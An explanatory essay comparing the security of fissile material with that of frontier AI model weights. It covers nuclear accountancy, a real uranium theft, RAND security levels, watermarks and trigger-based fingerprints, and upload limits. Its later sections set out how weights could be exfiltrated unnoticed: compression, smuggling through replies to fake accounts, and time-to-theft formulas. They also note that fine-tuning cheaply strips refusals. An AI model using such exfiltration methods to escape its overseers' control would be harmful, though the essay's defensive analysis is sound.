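# Where Fissile Material and Frontier AI Model Weights Differ as Objects of Security Cooperation

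## How nuclear material and model weights are protected, and why they are compared

Fissile material can sustain a fast nuclear chain reaction. The two kinds that matter most for bombs are plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), in which at least 20% of the atoms are uranium-235. States have cooperated for about half a century to protect this material from theft. Some people now propose similar cooperation to protect the weights of frontier AI models, meaning models at or near the highest capability of their time. Weights are the numbers that hold what a model has learned, and anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, the model. Fissile material and weights have little in common physically, but they are compared because producing each is the hardest step in making something dangerous.

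### Fissile material and the rules around it

Nobody can build a bomb from natural uranium, because less than 1% of it is uranium-235. Raising that share takes large numbers of centrifuges. The other route is to run uranium through a reactor and then extract plutonium from the spent fuel (reprocessing). *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that few states have had the means to do either on an industrial scale. States guard the material because it is much harder to obtain than knowledge of how to design a weapon. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a study of how governments might regulate AI through its chips, cites historical cases in which design information was not enough to produce a bomb.

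Three kinds of policy address that bottleneck, and debates about AI often conflate them. Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft or sabotage of nuclear material, mainly by people who do not act for a state. Safeguards are international checks that a state is not diverting its own civil material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out these checks at power plants and research reactors in states without nuclear weapons (Chatham House, *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, 2023). Non-proliferation policy is the wider effort to limit the number of nuclear-armed states. Its main treaty is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which came out of what Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* calls a tacit partnership between the United States and the Soviet Union. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary,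 had expected that eight more states might acquire the bomb by 1973.

Guards at a plutonium store protect it from thieves, while inspectors measure the plutonium because the state that employs the guards might divert some of it. Protecting model weights from theft is the same kind of work as guarding plutonium, but proposals for an "IAEA for AI" draw largely on inspection. An objection to one comparison therefore need not apply to the other.

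The main treaty on guarding nuclear material is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980 and entered into force in 1987. It obliges its parties to protect nuclear material in international transport, to criminalise offences such as stealing it, and to cooperate with one another. Its legal definition of nuclear material, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Security* (2026), is wider than fissile material and includes even natural uranium once it is no longer ore. A 2005 amendment extended the duty of protection to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, traces the amendment to fears of large-scale terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. The amendment needed ratification by two thirds of the parties, which took until May 2016.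 In April 2025 Mongolia became the 138th of the convention's 165 parties to join the amendment, according to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone*, which describes the two texts as the only legally binding international undertakings in the field.

INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), advises governments on how to set up and maintain physical protection, with stricter measures for material that is more useful in a bomb. States don't have to follow it unless another agreement requires them to, as some bilateral safeguards agreements do, according to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series*. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) calls INFCIRC/225 the recognised international benchmark. The IAEA is now revising it for the first time in more than a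 decade. NTI also notes that the current text has no explicit guidance on reducing or eliminating stocks of highly enriched uranium, although more than twenty countries have pledged not to use it in new civil facilities.

Those dates matter to anyone who treats nuclear security as a finished model for AI, because for nearly thirty years the binding international standards of protection covered only material in transit between countries. Each state decided how to protect the material it stored domestically.

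### Weights, and the five security levels

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on numbers called weights. Training sets their values. The developer starts with more or less random numbers, has the network predict what comes next in a stretch of text, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer repeats this an enormous number of times. Sastry and colleagues explain that the amount of computing grows with the number of weights, the volume of data and how often the developer reuses that data. Later rounds of training, which teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, change the same weights. After that the weights stay fixed. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference.

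Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training and pays only for inference (running the model), which is far cheaper. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. It puts inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than fifteen trillion tokens.

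The thief also escapes the owner's supervision. Ordinary customers send requests to the developer's servers without getting access to the weights, and the developer can log or block those requests or close the account. The thief needs only the model's architecture, the plan of how the network fits together, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thinks an attacker might infer it from them. Refusals trained into the model offer little protection because, as Klyman and Piliero note, a modest amount of further training removes them easily and cheaply.

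Developers have other secrets, but weights get special attention partly because they are easier to isolate. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights with the techniques and know-how behind a model, which are spread across source code, documents and people's heads. An employee can sometimes pass these on in a short conversation. Nuclear planners similarly centred their controls on the material rather than the physics.

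After interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to describe how well a developer protects its weights. Each level is defined by the attacker that a system should stop, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
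| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the handful of most capable states |

RAND words its claims more cautiously at higher security levels. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, describes an SL5 attack as comparable to a thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would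 probably take help from national security agencies. The task force behind the draft standard wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

The upper levels are based on expert judgment, and the experts disagreed. Some of RAND's interviewees thought the measures for SL3 would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Even so, at least one developer has tied its security requirements to the scale, with the wording "generally aligned with RAND SL 2". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this qualifier as vague.

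### The case for the comparison

The argument for treating model weights like fissile material begins with cost and scarcity, since both are made through a long industrial process that few can afford. Klyman and Piliero think that, on the whole, the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities, but they accept that neither a bomb nor a large language model can be made without finite physical inputs. They also note that in 2024 the United States and China controlled more than two thirds of the world's computing power for building AI models. Because there are few producers, there are few places to guard, at least at the frontier.

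Nuclear material and model weights are also compared because rivals can share an interest in protecting them. A government that fears its rival's AI may still want to keep both sides' best models away from criminal groups, much as Washington and Moscow agreed that other countries should not have nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero cite a more specific precedent, in which American officials shared the technology of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These coded locks prevent the use of a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and each side was safer if the other's weapons had good ones. The same argument extends easily to the security of model weights, although a country that hopes to steal its rival's weights would prefer them to be poorly protected.

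Sastry and colleagues draw the most detailed parallel, comparing two production lines. In one, miners dig uranium ore, mills process it into a concentrate known as yellowcake, and enrichment turns that into low-enriched uranium or HEU. In the other, factories make raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Every stage is slow, difficult and expensive, which gives governments a chance to monitor it. Chips may even be easier to monitor, because some steps in making advanced ones depend on a single company, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

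Sastry and colleagues call the analogy encouraging because nuclear controls have more or less worked. Nearly eighty years had passed without an act of nuclear terrorism, and they think the controls "likely deserve some credit". This caution is fair, since nobody can know what would have happened without the controls, and they also cite North Korea's weapons programme as a failure.

They also acknowledge limits to the comparison. Enrichment changes the uranium itself, whereas chips process data during training, so a chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. A capable model has a much wider range of uses than enriched uranium. Chips are also harder to detect at a border because they emit no radiation.

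The difference that matters most for theft is in the final product. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights. A leaked bomb design is not enough to build a bomb, because the builder still needs uranium, which is scarce, controlled and impossible to copy. Leaked weights let one person with moderate skill in machine learning avoid the need for the computing power used in training, and so bypass any controls on chips. Weights are expensive to produce, like enriched uranium, but as easy to copy as a blueprint. Sastry and colleagues treat this as a reason for strong cybersecurity and early regulation, not for giving up the comparison.

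### Does the nuclear framework mislead?

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gives three reasons to abandon the comparison. First, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, while the most consequential use of nuclear fission is a weapon. Second, AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that a group of states can keep from everyone else, as they can plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced ones to China. Third, a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old, crude bomb changes its standing, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

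These are good arguments against a regime to stop the spread of AI itself, but they bear less directly on theft. The objection about excludability concerns what goes into a model, while the weights of an unreleased model are excludable as long as the owner keeps them secure. The commentary answers that companies profit by making models widely available and that many release the weights, whereas no operator gives plutonium to the public. RAND concedes that once a developer has published a model's weights, there is no value in securing particular copies. That leaves a narrower class of models, those whose owners or governments want to keep the weights from getting out.

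Some of the contrasts also depend on an idealized account of nuclear security. Klyman and Piliero write that a hard line separates peaceful from military nuclear activity, and that enriching uranium to bomb grade has no peaceful purpose, but civil reactors have run on HEU for decades, which is why those twenty-odd countries had to pledge to convert or close them. Another common contrast is that Hiroshima united the world on the nuclear danger, while no such agreement exists about AI. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* grants that AI has had no comparable shock, but calls it too simple to say that the shock persuaded leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. The 2005 amendment also weakens this contrast, because states that all professed to fear nuclear terrorism took eleven years to bring it into force.

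*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) examines how the analogy is used in 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. The works fall into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. They justify the comparison by the power of both technologies, their dual use, and above all the scale of the possible harm. They also acknowledge differences, including AI's existence as software, the speed of its progress, the leading role of private companies, and the difficulty of verification.

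Hatz's central finding is that many uses of the nuclear comparison do not require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear strategy supplies vocabulary, such as "mutual assured AI malfunction", a term adapted from mutual assured destruction for a standoff in which each power could sabotage the other's AI projects. Nuclear history also makes radical proposals respectable, since statesmen of the 1940s seriously discussed putting all dangerous atomic work under an international body. It provides warnings too. The Soviet Union rejected the American version of that idea, the Baruch Plan, as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and a plan that locked in one country's lead in AI could well be rejected for the same reason. On this view, learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI, and why, is also useful.

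That is persuasive within limits. But Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case and end in recommendations for AI, so everyone in the sample had already found some use for the analogy. The sample can show how they use it, but not whether the policies they recommend are good. Nor do the four areas include protection against theft, where the nuclear field has the most practical experience.

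A failed analogy also teaches very little until someone identifies which practice fails and which property of AI makes it fail. Pointing out that AI is software is not enough, because inventory checks, rules against entering a vault alone, mock attacks on the perimeter and visits from foreign experts each depend on different properties of what is being guarded. Model weights share some of those properties with plutonium but not others.

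## Detecting and reversing a theft when the original stays in place

A thief who takes plutonium leaves the owner with less of it, so in principle the owner can detect the theft by measuring what is left. Nuclear operators routinely take such measurements, a practice known as material accountancy. The same method cannot detect the copying of model weights, because the owner still has everything they had before.

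### How material accountancy works

An operator divides a nuclear site into areas and keeps a ledger for each, recording everything that comes in or goes out. From time to time the operator measures what is physically there and compares it with the ledger. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (beginning inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory

The terms in brackets give the amount that should be present. A store that starts the year with 100 kg, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg should end with 90 kg. If the operator then measures 89 kg, the MUF is 1 kg. A positive MUF suggests a loss, and a negative one suggests a gain. Operators and national regulators use the calculation partly to catch thieves, while the IAEA checks it with its own measurements as part of safeguards. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against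 Diversion?*, points out that the IAEA has no formal authority over non-state threats, but that accounts good enough for its inspectors would also help an operator catch insiders.

In most reactors and fuel stores, the material comes in countable items, such as fuel assemblies, and the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero. If it isn't, an item is missing or the bookkeeping is inadequate, according to *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Plants that enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess spent fuel are harder to audit because they handle gases, powders and liquids in bulk. Staff have to weigh, sample and analyse the material, and every step adds some error. Material also lodges in pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure, and some leaves with the waste. These plants therefore expect a nonzero MUF, which can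 even be negative if they measure more material than their records show.

The operator must then judge whether measurement error could explain the MUF. *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024), a manual for accountancy software from Sandia National Laboratories, gives the usual model, in which a measured value equals the true value multiplied by (1 + random error + systematic error). Repeating a measurement averages out the random error but not the systematic error, such as that of a badly calibrated scale, which is wrong in the same direction every time. The IAEA publishes the combined uncertainty it expects when a plant closes its books: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for plutonium reprocessing, and 25% for a separate waste store.

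If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and closes its books once a year, a standard deviation in material unaccounted for (MUF) of 1% of throughput is 80 kg. If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of years and errors are normally distributed, they must set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A real loss of 132 kg would trigger that alarm only half the time, since errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, or about 263 kg in total.

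The IAEA defines a significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kg, the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. A thief who took that much from this plant over the year would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%.

The example is close to the reprocessing plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho in 1990. Lyman reports that Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated a threshold of 246 kg for that plant that year. The IAEA's expected uncertainty for such plants was 1% then and still is.

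Lyman also describes a large shortfall at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, where the MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. Much of it was probably dust stuck inside the equipment, but the instruments for measuring that dust had an uncertainty of around 15%, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator resisted cutting the equipment open until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and by November 1996 had brought the figure below 10 kg. It took years to establish that apparently nothing had been stolen.

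### Shorter periods, seals and cameras

An obvious remedy is to close the books more often, so that less material passes through between one balance and the next. For the same plant, with 1% uncertainty each time, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Time between balances | Plutonium handled | Standard deviation | Loss detected with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
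| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

Weekly balances would reveal the sudden loss of 8 kg, as Miller also concluded. But a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, because staff must clean out the equipment, measure everything and reconcile the anomalies. Near-real-time accountancy avoids shutting the plant down by estimating what is inside the equipment while it runs, but those estimates add errors that the table leaves out.

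A slow theft is harder to detect. A thief who takes 8 kg over a year removes about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly standard deviation. Shoman summarises a proof by the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech that if nobody knows the pattern of a slow loss in advance, no way of combining short balances detects it better than one balance over the whole period. Short balances are still useful for detecting abrupt thefts and helping to show when and where material went.

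Accounting systems also have to work in practice. In a 2001 paper written with European inspectors, officials from BNFL, which ran Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, said that near-real-time accountancy there was "fully operational". A pipe at Thorp later leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities, and nobody noticed for eight months. The plutonium never left the building, and the accountants, not the safety instruments, first spotted the problem, but the leak was beside one of the tanks where the plant measured its incoming material, which is about the best place for a loss to be noticed.

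Seals and cameras reduce how much inspectors have to measure. If a seal is intact and the recordings show nobody opening the container, an inspector can rely on the previous measurement, which inspectors call continuity of knowledge. Sealing also turns bulk material into items, since an inspector can count identified, sealed drums of powder. Similarly, for reactors that run for longer than a year between refuellings, IAEA inspectors leave the fuel inside a sealed core unchecked until the operator next opens it.

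All of this depends on inspectors having access. Iran has not let them return to any of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Without access, the IAEA cannot check its book inventory against the material itself.

### The theft at Podolsk

Leonid Smirnov was a chemical engineer who had worked for more than 25 years at the Luch research plant in Podolsk, south of Moscow. His job included weighing highly enriched uranium, recording it and handing it out to research teams. In 1992 prices in Russia began to rise much faster than his pay. He then read a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium. He explains in Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, a 1996 interview that gets his first name wrong, that the article gave him the idea of stealing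 some himself.

The plant allowed for about 3% of its uranium to disappear as "irretrievable losses" through spills and residues. Smirnov was careful enough to lose less than that, and reckoned he could keep about 1% a month without anything unusual appearing in the books. When his colleagues went out to smoke, he filled a small glass vial, wiped it down, ran a Geiger counter over it and put it in his pocket. The plant had no radiation detectors at its exits, and nobody searched bags. At home he emptied the vial into a jar on his balcony, and the next day he took the vial back to work and threw it in with waste for burning.

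He did this 25 to 30 times between May and September, according to Camp's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, and stopped when he thought he had matched the 1,200 grams in the article, but he had 1,538 grams of 90% enriched uranium. He hoped to sell it for $500, about two years' salary, and wanted a new refrigerator and a gas stove.

In October Smirnov packed the uranium in lead containers and set off for Moscow to look for a buyer. At Podolsk station he stopped to greet some neighbours. The police were after them for stealing batteries from their factory, and detained Smirnov too. When officers took an interest in the sealed containers, he told them what was inside because he was afraid they would open one and spill it. A court gave him three years' probation.

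Nobody at the plant had noticed that uranium was missing. Camp, who works at Sandia, blames the unusually high loss limit and the fact that Smirnov could work with the uranium alone. Smirnov also weighed it, so the accuracy of the records depended on his honesty.

An IAEA inspector might well have missed the theft too, because Smirnov's jar held about 1.4 kg of uranium-235 and the significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg. Current American rules are more sensitive, requiring an investigation when a plant's inventory difference exceeds both 300 grams of uranium-235 and three times its standard error. Smirnov's total would have easily exceeded the first threshold, and also the second if the plant's measurements were reasonably good. Because the uranium was physically missing, a second person with a decent scale and a tighter allowance could have discovered the loss even months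 later.

### Why an inventory cannot reveal a copied model

Suppose that an AI developer keeps ten authorised copies of a model's weights. For each one it stores a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file, which changes if anyone alters even one bit. An intruder copies one of the files to a computer outside the company. The next morning, the developer counts its copies and checks the files. There were ten copies at the start, nobody has added or removed any, and there are ten at the end, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. Every file is the right size and every hash matches. The developer would have got the same results if there had been no intruder.

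An inventory of weight files cannot show whether a theft took place, even though it is excellent by nuclear standards, since it consists entirely of countable items and involves no measurement error. The NRC warns that even an inventory difference of zero is no evidence that nobody has stolen nuclear material, but its reason is that errors can mask a loss. Better instruments reduce that risk, but they cannot reveal that weights were copied, because the original files are all still there.

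Stocktaking is still of some use to a developer. Hashes reveal tampering, and staff can notice if a hard drive is missing. A search of the company's own machines may also find an unauthorised copy on an employee's laptop. In nuclear accounting, this would be negative material unaccounted for (MUF), because the search found one more copy than the records show. But the search covers only machines the company controls, and a thief has good reason to keep the copy elsewhere.

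Nuclear weapon designs pose the same problem, because a spy can photograph them and leave the originals in the safe. Governments protect designs by classifying them, vetting the people who may read them, and recording who did, rather than by relying on inventories. These controls are a closer precedent for detecting a theft of weights than the material accounting at a plutonium plant.

### Logs, traffic and later evidence

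The first substitute for an inventory is an access log, which records which person or program read the weights, from which machine, at what time, and how much of the file was read. An engineer who has never worked on a model and suddenly reads all of its weights should be asked why. An intruder who controls the machine may be able to alter the log, so it has to be stored somewhere the intruder cannot reach. Even then, the first step of a theft can look identical to an authorised read, so a log in which nobody has noticed anything wrong does not rule out a theft.

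Developers can also monitor the data leaving their servers. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a server running a model predictably receives requests and sends back outputs in a standard format. Fairly simple inspection of its traffic can therefore flag anything else. But the server's workload varies a great deal from moment to moment, which can hide an intruder's activity. A thief might also send the weights out inside ordinary-looking replies to fake customer accounts.

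Brown and colleagues assume that a defender has a fixed probability *p* of noticing the thief on any given day, so a theft lasting *T* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. They set *p* at 0.1%, which means a month-long theft escapes notice 97% of the time and a year-long one 69% of the time. The 0.1% is an unmeasured assumption about thieves who take care to stay inconspicuous. The formula still shows why defenders want to slow a theft down, for instance by limiting how much data a server can send out.

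Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner has to detect the theft through logs and traffic monitoring, either while it is happening or from a record that someone later reads correctly. Stolen nuclear material is missing from the stock, so the owner can also find the theft later by checking an inventory, without relying on guards, logs or cameras. *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) reports such a case at a physics institute in Sukhumi, which a civil conflict in Georgia cut off in 1992. When Russian inspectors got back in five years later, they compared what was there with the 1992 inventory and found that about 2 kg of highly enriched uranium was missing.

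A developer that misses the theft has to wait for evidence to surface elsewhere. Somebody might post the weights online, an employee of the thief might talk, or an intelligence service might come across the file. A rival product might behave suspiciously like the developer's own, but its makers could have trained it on the model's outputs instead of stealing the weights. If the thief keeps quiet, evidence may never surface.

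### Getting nuclear material back

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium give off radiation, so border guards and police can search for them with detectors. This works better for plutonium, because highly enriched uranium is only weakly radioactive and a modest amount of lead hides it. At Podolsk station, however, the lead made the police curious.

In practice, detectors have played a small part. Potter and Sokova list 18 incidents between 1991 and 2001 involving highly enriched uranium or plutonium from the former Soviet Union, and note how each came to light. Undercover officers posed as buyers in Landshut, Munich and Moscow. A thief's brother asked a colleague to help find a buyer for 4.5 kg of uranium from a naval shipyard, and the colleague went to the authorities. An anonymous caller directed Czech police to a parked car containing 2.7 kg of uranium. German police found six grams of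 plutonium while searching a flat for an unrelated reason. Sukhumi is the only entry in which an inventory check plainly revealed the loss, and the only one in which the material was not recovered.

That makes recovery look easier than it is, because a theft usually got onto the list when the material was recovered. Potter and Sokova think the true number of cases is very probably much larger. The record is worse in the IAEA's database, which covers all kinds of radioactive material and to which 145 states report voluntarily. The American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts about 730 thefts and attempted thefts in the database since 1993, almost 55% of them during transport. More than half of the material stolen in transport is still missing, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving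 radioactive material* (2026), though most lost or stolen items are industrial and medical sources that can't be made into a nuclear bomb.

Once the authorities have a sample, a nuclear forensics laboratory can try to work out where it came from. The proportions of different isotopes reflect how a plant enriched the uranium or how long a reactor irradiated the fuel. Impurities can point to a particular chemical process. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of a little over 14 years, so the ratio of the two indicates when somebody last purified the plutonium. The samples from Landshut and Prague both contained uranium enriched to 87.7%, and Potter and Sokova name the same institute in Obninsk as the likely source of both.

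The origin of nuclear material is usually identified only as "likely", and it is described as unknown or unconfirmed for 12 of the 18 incidents. A laboratory needs reference data to compare a sample with, and states do not readily share the composition of their nuclear stocks.

When police seize stolen fissile material, the thief no longer has it, wherever it came from and even if the owner never noticed it was missing. Smirnov recalled that his plant did not know what to do with the uranium it got back. The plant's books had never shown a loss, so adding the kilogram and a half would have created a surplus.

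Governments think of much larger stocks in the same way. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that President Trump was considering sending special forces to seize Iran's near-bomb-grade uranium. Reuters reported that the head of the IAEA believed just over 200 kg of it was underground at Isfahan (both stories are in the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, March 2026*, 2026). Officials were worried that Iran had moved the uranium. That worry makes sense because the uranium has a location, and anyone who takes it leaves Iran without it.

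### Recognising stolen weights

Unlike fissile material, a copied file has no radiation or chemistry that could identify it. An exact copy can be identified by its hash, but a thief can change the hash by changing a single weight. The owner therefore needs a mark that survives changes, and researchers have developed two kinds. A forensic watermark is a hidden message that the owner writes into the weights. A fingerprint is a pattern, planted by the owner or already present, that identifies the model and others derived from it.

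Brown and colleagues tested a watermark for tracing stolen model weights. The watermark is a 128-bit message that records the time and place, such as a particular server, at which the owner marked that copy. They add redundant bits so that a decoder can repair some damage, then spread the result over randomly chosen weights in one layer of the model, changing each slightly. They choose changes that interfere as little as possible with the directions in which further training would push the weights. Marking a copy takes a tenth of a second on one high-end chip, so an owner could give every server its own mark and renew it often. If the file later turned up, the mark would show which copy the thief took and narrow down when.

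After further training (fine-tuning) on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the watermark's raw bits had flipped, and the decoder recovered the complete message without error. The researchers did not test the watermark against deliberate removal, and they marked only one layer, assuming that others would behave the same way. They also used little fine-tuning in this test. A thief who used their method to compress the weights before smuggling them out would have to repair the damage afterwards, and the researchers' main experiment used a billion tokens for that repair, about 800 times as many as the watermark test.

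Fingerprints have had more testing, with uneven results. In one family of methods, the owner trains the model to give a peculiar reply to a peculiar input, called a trigger, and later sends that input to a suspect model. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning erased the fingerprint left by an older trigger method, Chain&Hash. Its own fingerprint held up better, and was still recognisable nearly 100% of the time after the researchers merged the marked model with another one. In *DNF* (2026), one older method's success rate fell to 0% after two rounds of fine-tuning, while another's stayed at 100%. The second appears to be a version of a method that *KinGuard* found unreliable. *DNF* used 5,000 examples in each round and *KinGuard* up to 52,000, which may explain the disagreement and suggests that a 100% success rate applies only to the amount of tampering tested.

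*ForgetMark* (2026) takes the opposite approach by making a model forget certain things, so the gaps in its knowledge identify it. The gaps tend to survive when the model is merged with another, but they gradually fill in as fine-tuning continues.

Other methods compare how two models work internally and don't require the owner to plant anything. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes one that gave similarity scores close to 1, the maximum, for every fine-tuned descendant in the test. Methods that compare the weights directly did clearly worse on some of the same models. *FNF* (2026) reports a method that can still identify copied weights after someone repackages them in a model with different dimensions and a different architecture. These results are the most promising for an owner because a thief cannot easily remove a pattern that is part of how the model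 works.

They also require the most access. *FNF* grew out of a civil problem, in which developers download an open-weight model, alter it slightly and announce it as their own. In those cases, anyone can usually inspect the suspect model's weights. An owner looking for stolen weights may only be able to send questions to a suspect model, which is enough to test for a trigger but not to read a watermark. If the thief runs the model privately, the owner cannot query it at all.

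### Why seizing one copy restores nothing

Suppose the police find the stolen weights on a server, with a watermark identifying the machine and week they came from. According to Brown and colleagues, the owner gains proof that the model is theirs, a chance to fix the vulnerability the thief used, and grounds for legal action. The threat of being identified may also deter some thieves. None of this takes the model away from the thief, who could have made another copy in the minutes before the police reached the server.

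Sting operations have recovered a lot of nuclear material, and an officer who buys 2 kg of uranium in one takes it off the market. But someone who sells an officer stolen weights can sell the same file again the next day. Deleting the file in front of witnesses doesn't prove that there are no copies on disks in other countries. To reverse the theft, the owner would have to find every copy and know there were no others, but no test can rule out another copy.

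Recovering part of what was stolen also helps much less with model weights than with fissile material. A group that wants a bomb has to accumulate material (Smirnov's haul was about one eighteenth of a significant quantity), so every seizure sets it back. If the police find nine of ten copies of a model, the thief still has the whole model in the tenth. The owner can, however, interrupt a theft in progress. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is far less valuable than the whole, so a thief stopped halfway may gain little. The time available to stop the thief depends on the size of the file.

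## File size as a partial counterpart to physical mass

The weights of a frontier model make an unusually large file. Brown and colleagues give the example of a model with 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes (TB). The text that such a model writes is tiny by comparison. They assume that the average user receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. An owner can exploit this difference with an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a data centre in a given time. If the outgoing cable can carry only 50 gigabytes (GB) a day, an intruder who controls every computer in the building still can't send more than that over it.

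### The idea of an upload limit

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 essay by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, works out the idea, though Greenblatt expected that specialists already knew the basic proposal. Exfiltration means moving data out of a protected system without permission. Weights are too large to move out in moments, unlike the data defenders usually worry about, such as source code or a dissident's emails. A limit on upload volume also keeps working after intruders have taken over the servers, because a simple device on the cable can enforce it and several independent meters can check the total.

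The owner can't set the limit below what customers need, so the idea depends on how much data a model sends out in normal use. Greenblatt estimated this from the economics of training. A developer that wants the most capable model for its money trains on roughly 20 tokens of text per weight. It probably won't run that model on more than 10 to 100 times as many tokens as it used in training, because with more use than that, training a better model would have been a better investment. The model reads most of those tokens, and only the ones it writes have to be sent out. Greenblatt concluded that a top model's lifetime output would be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its file, and with heavy compression might be smaller.

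He gave a 25% chance that a limit could cheaply stop anyone from taking the weights without physically entering the data centre. He gave a 60% chance to the weaker claim that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful defence, even without a guarantee. Both figures are guesses, and he says he is not a security expert.

Later estimates of traffic favour the weaker claim. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users, who at 30 kilobytes each would receive 3 TB of text a day, nearly the size of the model. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use a 1 TB model and 1 TB of traffic a day as their example. Such a service sends out 365 times the size of its model in a year. Any limit high enough to meet its customers' needs would eventually let a thief send out all the weights, though a limit can make the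 theft slow.

### How long a theft takes

The time a thief needs, in days, is

T = M / (c × B)

where M is the size of the file, c is the factor by which the thief compresses it, and B is the number of bytes a day that the thief can move unnoticed. With a 1 TB model, no compression and all of a 1 TB daily flow, T is one day.

A thief who used the whole flow would cut off every customer, so in practice B is some fraction of it. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief could control up to 200,000 of the 100 million accounts and use a tenth of the data sent to those accounts. The table applies the formula to their 3.6 TB model.

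| What each user receives in a day | Data the thief can take in a day | Time to take the whole file |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.6 GB | 16 years |
| The same, plus one image | 31 GB | 4 months |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 607 GB | 6 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 23,100 GB | 4 hours |

File size therefore protects a model that outputs only text, but offers little protection for one that outputs video. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on its own servers and tightly limiting how much data those servers can send to the machines that generate speech and images.

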